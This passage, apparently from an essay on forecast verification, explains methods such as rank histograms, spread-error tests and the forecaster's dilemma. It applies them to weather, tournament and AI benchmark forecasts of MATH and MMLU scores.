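According to *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, unreliable ensembles can still produce a flat histogram. This can easily happen when lead times are mixed. If a forecaster's ranges are too wide three years ahead, which produces a hump, and too narrow three months ahead, which produces a U, the two shapes can roughly cancel out, so each lead time needs its own histogram. A U shape can also mislead, because a forecaster who is far too high on half the questions and far too low on the other half will produce one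 even if the ranges are a sensible width.

The spread-error test more directly compares the standard deviation the forecaster stated at each lead time with the typical size of the error (the square root of the average squared error). On average, the two should match. Haiden and colleagues found a very good match for one standard measure of large-scale air pressure in the winter of 2024–25. For temperature about 1.5 km up, the ensemble's spread was too small, and the mismatch had grown since previous winters.

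A forecaster's stated uncertainty can match its errors on average even if the forecaster can't tell which cases are risky. For example, the US National Hurricane Center sizes its "cone", the map of where a storm may go, so that two-thirds of its errors over the past five years would fall inside. For the Atlantic in 2026, that gives a radius of 39 nautical miles at 24 hours, 95 at 72 and 200 at 120. These radii reflect past errors at each lead time, but they are the same for every storm, and some storms are much harder to predict than others.

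ECMWF therefore also sorts its forecasts into groups by stated spread, from narrow to wide, and checks whether the actual error rises from group to group. Its forecasts usually do better on this test at longer lead times. Six days ahead, the spread mostly shows where and when errors will be large, but one day ahead it does so only moderately well. So even when professionals get daily feedback, their forecasts can become narrower and more accurate as the date nears while the stated spread becomes a worse guide to which forecasts to trust.

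### Jumpiness

Forecasts for a given day should change as new information comes in, but needless changes make planning harder. ECMWF measures this jumpiness by comparing the forecast issued five days before a given moment with the one issued a day earlier for the same moment. The NHC checks its hurricane track forecasts in a similar way. From 2023 to 2025, its Atlantic forecasts four and five days ahead were about as accurate as those from one leading blend of models, and changed less from one issue to the next.

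The least jumpy forecast isn't necessarily the best one, since a forecaster who never changes anything has no jumpiness at all. The right amount follows from the same reasoning as Augenblick and Rabin's identity. If each forecast makes full use of what the forecaster knows, the change between an early and a late forecast has no correlation with the error that remains, so

(average squared error, early) = (average squared error, late) + (average squared change)

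Suppose forecasts of an AI milestone's date are typically off by 10 months when made early and 8 months when made late. The typical change between the early and late forecasts should then be 6 months, because 10² − 8² = 6². A typical change of 9 months would mean the forecaster is overreacting to news. If it is only 2 months, the forecaster is moving in the right direction but too slowly, and the next change will probably go the same way. The test requires both forecasts to answer exactly the same question.

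### Why some error remains at the end

Weather forecasts get worse with lead time because small errors in the starting state grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied how fast. While an error is small, it doubles at a steady rate, so an initial error *e₀* becomes

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/τ)

after a time *t*, where *τ* is the doubling time. The forecast is useless once the error reaches *E*, the typical difference between two unrelated days at that time of year. Ignoring the slowdown near the limit, that takes *τ* × log₂(E/e₀). With a doubling time of two days and a starting error of 1/64 of the limit, the forecast lasts for 12 days. Halving the starting error gains two more days. Buizza and Leutbecher list published estimates of the doubling time, which fell from five days in 1966 to three in 1969, about two in 1982 and as little as 1.5 in 2002.

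Lorenz's 1969 work suggested that better measurements cannot extend forecasts indefinitely, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. If the first halving of the starting error extends the forecast by two days, the second by one day, the third by half a day and so on, the total gain can never exceed four days. For one version of the model, Lorenz calculated a limit of 16.8 days for any initial error, however small. That limit applies to the detailed weather. ECMWF notes that its monthly and seasonal forecasts have skill beyond two weeks, provided forecasters are careful about which scales they try to predict.

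Lorenz's formula also shows why the error doesn't vanish when the date arrives, since at *t* = 0 it is still *e₀*. A straight line through the NHC's average errors for 12 to 48 hours in 2025, extended back to a lead time of zero, gives an error of about 10 nautical miles. Part of this error arises because the official track smooths out a storm's short wobbles, so it can be 5 to 10 miles from where forecasters correctly saw the eye.

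Better measurements of current weather improve forecasts most at short lead times. In November 2024, ECMWF upgraded its system in several ways, including making more use of temperature readings from weather stations to set each forecast's starting conditions. Winter temperature forecasts for the northern hemisphere improved by 11% one day ahead, but only 2% ten days ahead.

Uncertainty about what AI can do today leaves a similar minimum error, but unlike in weather forecasts, that error stays constant over time on the scale of doublings. If METR's task time horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3 today, a forecast that extends the trend will be wrong by the same factor in later years. The error from misjudging the pace of progress does grow with lead time. Better tests of current models would therefore improve a three-month forecast a lot and a ten-year forecast very little.

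### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasters by dramatic events. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though they won their appeals. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is unfair. If only disasters count, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

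The simulation draws 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. A "perfect" forecaster knows all of the predictable part. An "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run average and always predicts zero. An "extremist" forecaster adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast without justification.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
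| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Across all outcomes, the extremist is nearly four times as far off as the perfect forecaster, but the extremist does better on the highest 5%. Luck usually helps make an outcome extreme, and nobody can forecast luck. In this set-up, only a third of an outcome is predictable on average, so when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

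Lists of AI surprises have this flaw. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving within a year, and one does arrive, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A bolder forecaster gives each a 90% chance. If a list of surprises includes only the milestone that arrived, the cautious forecaster's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.81 and the bolder one's is 0.01. Over all ten milestones, the scores are 0.09 and 0.73.

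The surprises may still be important, and AI forecasters may well have been too cautious. But a list of early arrivals would look much the same whether or not they were. The record should include both Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and the arguments that ryan_greenblatt found reasonably compelling, which overestimated progress in 2025. Sceptics who collect only failed predictions make the same mistake as people who list only early arrivals.

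Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what the forecaster said, never by what happened. One can take every milestone that a forecaster called unlikely and count how many arrived. People who care mainly about extreme outcomes can still give those outcomes more weight, as long as they score every case. With the CRPS, for example, they can count only the thresholds above some high level:

weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

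where *w(x)* is 1 above that level and 0 below it. A forecaster who keeps predicting extremes that never come then pays for it.

### What a fair test of AI forecasts needs

AI forecasters can use all of these methods, but they lack the conditions that make the methods work so well for weather. The NHC's five-year averages are based on 1,824 forecasts at 12 hours and 531 at five days. AI forecasters have far fewer results, and these tend to be correlated, because one strong model can break records on a dozen benchmarks in a week. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.3, twenty questions give as much information about the average as three independent ones would, and a hundred questions give hardly more. Correlation also causes problems in meteorology, where *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) showed that it distorts rank histograms, using temperature and wind forecasts for 90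 US weather stations.

The physics of the atmosphere also stays the same from year to year, so the NHC can set next season's cone from its past errors. The Atlantic circles for 2026 are at most 8% smaller than those for 2025. By contrast, METR's estimate of the doubling time more than halves if it is measured from 2024 instead of 2019. Ranges based on AI forecasters' past errors might be badly wrong as soon as the pace of AI progress changed.

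AI also has no climatology to use as a baseline. CLIPER5 draws on Atlantic storms since 1931, but "the best AI score in December" has no comparable long-run distribution, because records only go up. The available substitutes are "no change" and "the trend continues". The trend rule needs a starting year fixed in advance. Otherwise, someone can pick whichever trend turned out to fit.

A fair test doesn't need thousands of cases, but it does need forecasts collected in a suitable way. The same people should answer the same question several times before its date, because otherwise a change in the forecasts might only reflect a change in the questions or the panel. They should give full distributions, or at least several percentiles, because a best guess alone can't be used to check whether the distribution was too wide or too narrow. Whoever runs the test must fix the list of milestones before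 anyone knows the results, and must keep those that come late or never come.

Milestones that have not arrived can still be used to test forecasts. If a forecaster in 2022 gave a milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2025 and a 90% chance by 2030, and it has not arrived by December 2026, the 70% forecast can be scored but the 90% forecast cannot yet. Forecasters could follow the example of the NHC's outlooks for disturbed weather, which include disturbances that never become storms. Every January, they could state the chance that each outstanding milestone will arrive within one year and within three. This would not require knowing how far away a milestone really was. If forecasters can tell when a milestone is getting close, those they give a 60% chance should arrive much more often than those they give 10%, and their forecasts should beat the trend rule by more on the one-year questions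 than on the three-year ones.

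## What do forecasting tournaments show about accuracy and lead time?

Forecasters usually get more accurate on a given question as its date approaches. In one large public record, however, forecasts made more than five years ahead scored better than those made within a year. This conflict mostly disappears when forecasts of the same event are compared with each other. Little of this evidence concerns AI, but it includes forecasts by thousands of people of the same events, whose outcomes are now known. AI forecasting mostly lacks such data.

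### Within a year of the event

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world politics. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers online for the Good Judgment Project, which won. As Kokotajlo (2019) explains in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about events more than a month but less than a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%.

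The scoring rewarded people for being right early, because it averaged Brier scores across days as well as questions. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% on a question that stays open for 100 days and ends in a yes. One moves to 90% after 20 days, the other after 80. The first averages a Brier score of 0.058 and the second 0.202. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the project's wins to finding ways to move probabilities towards 0 or 1 faster than its rivals.

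Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, followed the project's forecasters over three years. On questions about politics, forecasts became more accurate over a few months as information came in. Confidence rose roughly in step with accuracy, so the forecasts stayed fairly well calibrated.

Accuracy also depended heavily on who was forecasting. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This may not hold for other subjects, since, as Kokotajlo points out, information about the weather goes stale in days while information about the climate lasts for decades. Mellers et al. (2014) also found that training in probability and working in teams improved both calibration and resolution. If better forecasters join a question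 late, or people get training halfway through, average accuracy will rise even if nobody learns anything new about the question as its date approaches.

### Changing their minds too much

Forecasters can reach the right answer and still change their minds too often before they get there. A Bayesian's squared revisions should on average equal the uncertainty they remove. Augenblick and Rabin tested this using forecasts from 3,408 of the project's forecasters on 291 events, with each person giving an average of just over two forecasts per question.

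The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, the squared revisions add up to 0.30 on average instead of 0.25. The extra 0.05 is equivalent to moving about 16 percentage points and back once for no reason.

Excess movement looks like a personal habit. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, its correlation between the first and second halves of a year was 0.71. Random errors in stating probabilities could explain the result only if they had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a belief near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly large. The project paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so they may have been less careful than people with money at stake.

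Two other sources came much closer to the ideal. An algorithm's estimates of a baseball team's chance of winning, updated after each play, moved 7% too little. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

The volunteers' uncertainty shrank despite the excess movement. But their moves toward 0% or 100% tended to partly reverse, so forecasts above 50% later fell on average and those below 50% rose. Excess movement doesn't show whether people finished too confident, because it can have different causes. Someone who overreacts to news moves too much and becomes too certain, but someone who forgets what they knew before the news also moves too much and stays too uncertain.

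### Up to 25 years ahead

Evidence about longer lead times is scarce. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for it in past forecasting exercises but learned little from them, partly because many forecasts were too vague to judge and few included probabilities.

One small exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scores forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in multiples of 10%.

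These events, like AI milestones, may or may not happen by a deadline. For every case, the baseline in the table uses the actual frequency of events at that lead time as the forecast. It is hard to beat because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

| Subject and lead time | Share that happened | Baseline's Brier score | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
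| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with lead time on both subjects, and 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. But the Brier scores exaggerate how much better people were at forecasting the near future, because fewer things happen in 5 years than in 25, and everybody gets a low score on rare events. Relative to the baseline, skill on borders rose from about 12% at 25 years to 36% at ten, but was no higher at five (33%). These percentages are rough because the published scores have only two decimals.

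On nuclear weapons, the specialists could tell likely cases from unlikely ones at every lead time. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. At five years, the averages were 58% and 3%. The evidence is thin, though, because the only cases that happened were India, Pakistan and North Korea, and only Pakistan's happened within the five-year window. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

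They then extrapolated the growth in errors beyond 25 years. On their curves, border forecasts become no better than giving every question a 50% chance after just over 50 years, while the nuclear specialists still beat that rule at 100 years. That rule is easy to beat, since it scores 0.25 and the baseline in the table never scores worse than 0.17. The curves are also based on only three lead times.

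The study also checked whether each person's forecasts for different deadlines fitted together. If the chance of an event in one period is *f* and stays constant, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

so a 20% chance in five years implies 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for five years gave less than this for the longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues favour the explanation that people stuck too closely to their first number. But someone who is unsure of the hazard rate *should* give less. With the heavy-tailed model of waiting times described earlier, a 20% chance in five years implies only 33% in ten and 56% in 25.

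In 1997, the study's participants gave their forecasts for 2002, 2007 and 2022 together, and nobody asked them about 2022 again as it came closer. The results therefore show how accuracy falls as people look further ahead from the same starting point, but not whether a forecast for a particular year improves as that year approaches.

### How distant forecasts can look better

Public forecasting websites have far more data, which at first seems to show that forecasts are more accurate when made further ahead. On PredictionBook, anyone can post a prediction and others can assign it a probability. The average scores below come from a sample of 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 users.

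| Lead time | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The last column gives the expected score, the average of p(1 − p), which falls as probabilities get closer to 0 or 1. From the shortest lead times to the longest, the actual score improved by 0.022 and the expected score by 0.020. So nearly all of the apparent advantage at long lead times came from people giving more extreme probabilities, as we would expect if the distant questions were easier.

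A difference in difficulty can reverse the result. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose a website has hard questions, on topics such as elections and share prices, which people mostly forecast a few months ahead. It also has easy questions, on topics such as population growth, which people mostly forecast years ahead.

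| Invented example | Brier score over a year ahead | Brier score under a year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 0.24 (100 forecasts) | 0.20 (900 forecasts) |
| Easy questions | 0.10 (900 forecasts) | 0.06 (100 forecasts) |
| All questions together | 0.114 | 0.186 |

Scores improve by 0.04 on both easy and hard questions as the date approaches. The combined scores still get worse because most distant forecasts are about easy questions and most near ones are about hard questions.

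In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for this pattern in data from PredictionBook and from Metaculus, a forecasting site with stricter rules for its questions. Across individual forecasts, the correlation between lead time and Brier score was close to zero on both sites. It was −0.02 on PredictionBook, where distant forecasts did slightly better, and +0.02 on Metaculus, where they did slightly worse. When niplav compared whole questions, those that took longer to settle received slightly better forecasts on PredictionBook (a correlation of −0.05), with no detectable difference on Metaculus. Within a single question, however, later forecasts were generally more accurate on both sites.

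The direction of that last result is much more trustworthy than its size. On Metaculus the average slope was 0.003 per day. At that rate, a forecast would exceed the worst possible Brier score within a year. Questions with a few closely spaced forecasts can produce implausible slopes, and for PredictionBook niplav had to exclude questions with fewer than ten forecasts. A more stable method subtracts each question's average score from the scores of its forecasts. It also shows earlier forecasts doing worse on both sites, but the effect is very small.

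niplav suspects that the difference between questions is too small for Simpson's paradox to fully explain PredictionBook's odd result. Forecasts on both sites also mostly have short lead times, with a median of about four months. The data don't establish the lead time at which forecasts become worthless. niplav fitted two plausible curves to the same Metaculus forecasts, and one put that point at 3.6 years and the other at 75 days.

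### Most things don't happen

PredictionBook's users overestimated the chance that events would happen, more so at longer lead times. A straight-line correction, fitted to half of the forecasts by the more active users, gives a rough estimate of how much.

| Lead time | What a forecast of 70% was worth |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 64% |
| 1 to 3 years | 53% |
| 3 to 5 years | 54% |
| Over 5 years | 49% |

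These figures are approximate, and beyond a year the correction didn't make the other half of the forecasts well calibrated, but the direction is clear. A likely explanation is that most questions ask whether a particular thing will happen, and people can imagine many more things than will happen. Forecasters can also feel reckless giving a plausible-sounding event less than 10% when the deadline is years off.

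When PredictionBook's users gave a distant event less than a 50% chance, it usually didn't happen, and their probabilities should have been even lower. Ordinary overconfidence would instead have made probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

The bias varies by subject. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, the 25-year forecasts for nuclear weapons were 6 percentage points too high on average, but those for border changes were 3 points too low. Applying a correction from PredictionBook to another subject, including AI, requires first checking which way forecasters on that subject tend to err.

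### Comparing like with like

Testing whether uncertainty shrinks as a date nears requires comparing forecasts of the same question made at different times. Comparisons between questions mix the effect of lead time with differences in difficulty, and more data won't fix that. Even within one question, better scores don't always mean that forecasters have learned much.

One reason is that less time remains for the event to happen. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within a year, at a constant hazard rate. If it hasn't happened with one month left, the chance that it will still happen in time is only 6%. The expected Brier score has fallen from 0.25 to 0.05, and the forecaster only needed to notice that the event hadn't happened yet. A fair baseline would make the same adjustment.

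Another problem is how to measure the time left. niplav counts back from the day a question was settled. For a question about whether something will happen by a deadline, that can be the day it happened. Some forecasts counted as "a week ahead" may therefore come from people who were watching the event unfold. For milestones, grouping forecasts by the time left until the deadline is better, because the deadline is known in advance.

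Few PredictionBook users ever revised a forecast, and three of them made half of the 9,230 revisions. The site's within-question results therefore mostly compare early forecasts by some people with later forecasts by others. The Good Judgment Project asked the same people repeatedly, but on questions that mostly lasted less than a year. None of these data sets follows a stable group of forecasters on the same questions at lead times of several years, which matter most for preparing for AI.

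## Did successive forecasts of the same benchmark scores improve?

Forecasts of scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH became much more accurate between 2021 and 2022, mainly because a new model had already made most of the progress that the earlier forecasts missed. On a second benchmark, MMLU, the same crowd's error grew. These two benchmarks are AI's closest equivalent to the hurricane center's records, because several groups forecast the same scores for the same dates more than once. The forecasts date from 2019 to 2024, when the best models were far weaker than they are now.

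### The 2021 forecasts

In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). One benchmark was MATH, a set of math competition problems with free-form answers that Steinhardt's research group had released. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested vision.

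The MATH record at the time was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, a pace Steinhardt thought was fast. The record on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI had almost reached the 2025 forecast in under a year. On MMLU, forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The vision forecasts were much closer. Accuracy was 2 points higher than expected on video recognition and 4 points lower on images altered to fool the model.

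The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model whose results appeared on the last day that counted for the forecast. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. When a record moves in jumps, a small error in timing can cause a large error in the score predicted for a fixed date.

The ranges were narrow partly because Hypermind's software limited the standard deviation that people could enter and didn't let them combine several curves into one forecast. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's review recalled that the limit had "massively constrained some predictions". The prizes were also small, at about $20 per person for each question.

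But the limit can't explain the miss on MATH. One participant, Eli Lifland, had not used the full width available for that question, and thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. (On MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% range if he could have entered any distribution.) Steinhardt had also paid a separate group, Samotsvety, to forecast the MATH record for 2026 using software without such limits. Four years early, Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

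### The 2022 forecasts

Steinhardt did not publish numerical forecasts in the first round but did in the second. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) bases its MATH forecast first on the trend. The record had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85.1% by June 2023 at that pace. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a huge early gain, so Steinhardt guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of the old pace, reaching 71%. He also arrived at 71% by considering specific improvements that researchers might make, such as better ways to choose among a model's many attempted answers. He estimated a 12% chance of hardly any progress, based on how often laboratories published record-setting work.

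Steinhardt considered adjusting upwards because of past underestimates, then moved the median to 73%, closer to Metaculus's 74%. The result was 69.6%. For MMLU, Steinhardt's median was 82%, and the result was 86.4%, scored by OpenAI's GPT-4.

Metaculus kept its own versions of both questions open for longer. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* give its last forecasts for June 2023, shown below beside the earlier ones.

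| Benchmark and date | Forecaster | Lead time | Median | Range | Result | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | 9 to 11 months | 12.7% | – | 50.3% | Above the 90% range |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind, in 2021 | 21 to 23 months | 21% | – | 69.6% | 49 points above the median |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind, in 2022 | 11 months | 64.1% | – | 69.6% | Inside the range |
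| MATH, June 2023 | Steinhardt | 11 months | 73% | 55–90% (10th–90th percentile) | 69.6% | 41st percentile |
| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus | Last forecast | 76.3% | 70.7–79.5% (25th–75th) | 69.6% | Below the 25th percentile |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | 9 to 11 months | 57.1% | – | 67.5% | Above the 90% range |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind, in 2022 | 11 months | 72.5% | – | 86.4% | Far above the range |
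| MMLU, June 2023 | Steinhardt | 11 months | 82% | 77–89% (25th–75th) | 86.4% | 66th percentile |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Metaculus | Last forecast | 86.6% | 85.6–87.9% (25th–75th) | 86.4% | Just below the median |

Steinhardt was well calibrated partly because he allowed for more uncertainty. His 10th-to-90th percentile range for MATH was 35 points wide, for a date less than a year away. In 2021, Hypermind's crowd gave a range of only about 20 points, from 40% to 60%, for a date nearly four years away. The two ranges may not use the same percentiles, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

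Two results are too few to establish that a forecaster is well calibrated, but Steinhardt had also published reasons that could be checked. Reviewing them a year later, Steinhardt attributed about 9 points of the gain on MATH to GPT-4 being larger than Minerva and better proportioned, 8 to training on step-by-step solutions, and 2 to more training data, then subtracted a point because GPT-4 had less mathematical text. Steinhardt had originally listed most of these factors and estimated their effects roughly correctly, but had mainly overlooked that larger models are usually trained on more data too.

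Steinhardt's median forecast beat a simple trend on MATH but only matched it on MMLU. On MATH, the median missed by 3 points, while the straight-line extrapolation missed by more than 15. On MMLU, Steinhardt had estimated past progress at 1.2 points a month. Adding a year of that to the 67.5% record gives 82%, the same as the median Steinhardt reached by a longer method.

### Less lead time, or a lesson learned?

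Hypermind's 2021 forecast of the June 2023 MATH score was 49 points too low, while its 2022 forecast was only 5.5 points too low. By the second forecast, the lead time had halved and the crowd had just been badly surprised, so either could explain the improvement. Both times, the median forecast was 14 points above the record at the time. The forecast rose by 43 points because the record had risen by that much, from 6.9% to 50.3%.

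So nearly all of the improvement came from reading about Minerva. Forecasters also learned something about the pace of progress, since they now expected the same 14-point gain in half the time, but the record rose by 19 points. Their skill relative to a forecast of no change improved from 22% to 72%. One would expect this if shorter lead times help forecasters mainly because more of the progress has already happened and is public.

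Another way to check whether forecasters learned is to compare the two rounds at a lead time of about a year. The last column below shows how much of the actual rise the median forecast predicted.

| Hypermind forecast | Record when forecast | Median | Result | Share of the rise anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 to 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 13% |
| MATH, 2022 to 2023 | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 72% |
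| MMLU, 2021 to 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 56% |
| MMLU, 2022 to 2023 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 26% |

The crowd does not appear to have learned that benchmarks in general rise faster than it expects, since only its MATH forecasts fit that pattern. On MMLU, it underestimated one year's progress, then forecast a smaller rise for the following year, and the actual rise was large.

That forecast was hard to defend even in July 2022. Minerva had scored 75.0% on MMLU's 19 scientific and technical subjects, while DeepMind's Chinchilla, which held the overall record of 67.5%, had scored 54.9% on them. Using Minerva's score for those subjects and Chinchilla's for the rest gives 67.5 + (19/57) × (75.0 − 54.9), or 74.2%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that Hypermind's median of 72.5% was below what the two models could already achieve together, and thought there was a 65% chance that somebody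 would combine their strengths within the year.

The 2022 figures may include forecasts from the previous year that nobody had updated, a possibility that a participant raised in the comments on Steinhardt's review. If they do, the comparison understates how much active forecasters learned. The same participant suspected that less informed people made forecasts closer to the current record because Hypermind showed it next to the question. That would fit the median forecast for MATH, which stayed 14 points above the record.

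The 2021 forecasts can also show how errors grow with lead time, since they all came from one crowd at one moment. In percentage points the errors hardly grow, because a score can't exceed 100%, but the ratio of right to wrong answers has no such limit. For June 2022, the forecast implied a ratio of about 0.15 and the best model achieved 1.01, which is 7 times as high. For June 2023, the actual ratio was 9 times the forecast. For June 2025, it was at least 17 times the forecast, because the record had already reached 94.8% by the start of that year, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

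Errors therefore increased with lead time, but most of the four-year error was already present at a lead time of one year. All three errors include the same jump by Minerva, so they provide much less evidence than three independent tests would.

By July 2022, after the jump, Metaculus had a median of 88% for June 2025. This was still too low, by at least 7 points, but the actual ratio of right to wrong answers was now only about 2.5 times the forecast, or a little more, instead of 17. Shortening the lead time from four years to three could hardly have done that by itself. (The forecasters were different people, which may account for some of it.)

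### The last months

Metaculus's forecast of the MATH score for June 2023 became narrower but less accurate. In July 2022, its median was 74% and its 75th percentile was 83%. In its last forecast, the median was 76.3% and the 75th percentile was 79.5%. The gap between them fell from 9 points to 3, while the median's error grew from 4 points to almost 7.

The reason may be a dispute over what counted. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper that reported the winning score, also reported a score about 10 points higher from a version that used a trained checker to choose among answers. That version had learned from data that the contest rules didn't allow. Anyone who expected it to count would have forecast nearly 80%, and could have been 10 points too high even if they knew exactly what AI could do.

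A few weeks later, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3%, which raised a similar question about whether to allow tools. A commenter involved with the benchmark argued that contest problems lose much of their point if a short script can try a thousand answers, and that the human results used for comparison came from people without calculators. Others thought that banning tools made no sense for an AI. Setting detailed rules early removes this kind of uncertainty, but waiting does not.

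Metaculus's last median for the MMLU question was 0.2 points off. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023, more than three months before the deadline, and no model beat it by June, so a forecast of no change since March would have been exactly right. The final median for the MATH question for the start of 2025 was similarly close, at 95.05%, with quartiles of 92.9% and 97.2%, compared with a result of 94.8%.

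Metaculus's forecast of the June 2024 MATH score rose from 83% in July 2022 to 88.9% in August 2023 and later to 91.1%. Its forecast for June 2025 rose from 88% to 96.8%. A few consecutive increases are weak evidence, but they look more like the hesitant updating described earlier than like the overreaction of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

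In 2022, a larger group forecast the same benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with more time and more debate. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages from June to October, they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views about threats to humanity.

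On MATH, however, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially by October. In the first stage, with a median submission date in July, their 95th percentile for the 2024 record was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved. The shorter lead time can't explain the change, since it fell by only about three months, from roughly two years. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had failed to foresee Minerva, and perhaps had run out of time to take it into account. One participant cited the results of the Hypermind contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The AI experts had forecast higher scores from the start, possibly because more of them had heard about Minerva in time.

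According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups still gave low probabilities to the scores AI systems went on to achieve on three benchmarks, including QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters' probability for the outcome | Experts' probability for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
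| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These figures are most naturally read as the chances of a score at least as high as the real one. On that reading, the results fell between the 80th and 93rd percentiles for superforecasters and between the 57th and 79th for experts. Both groups' forecasts were too low every time, but none of the results would have fallen outside a 90% range. This failure was much milder than Hypermind's in 2021, and the lead time was about twice as long. As with Hypermind, faster general progress in language models than expected could alone explain all three results.

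Steinhardt had tried to judge the XPT forecasts a year early by comparing them with newer ones from Metaculus. In August 2023, Metaculus's forecasts implied a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 25% chance that the MATH record would exceed theirs for that benchmark. The institute's figures suggest that neither record did. Using a later forecast in place of the actual result is reasonable when nothing better exists, but here it was somewhat unfair to the superforecasters.

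The experts' advantage was specific to AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So both groups' low AI forecasts didn't come from a general habit of underrating technology.

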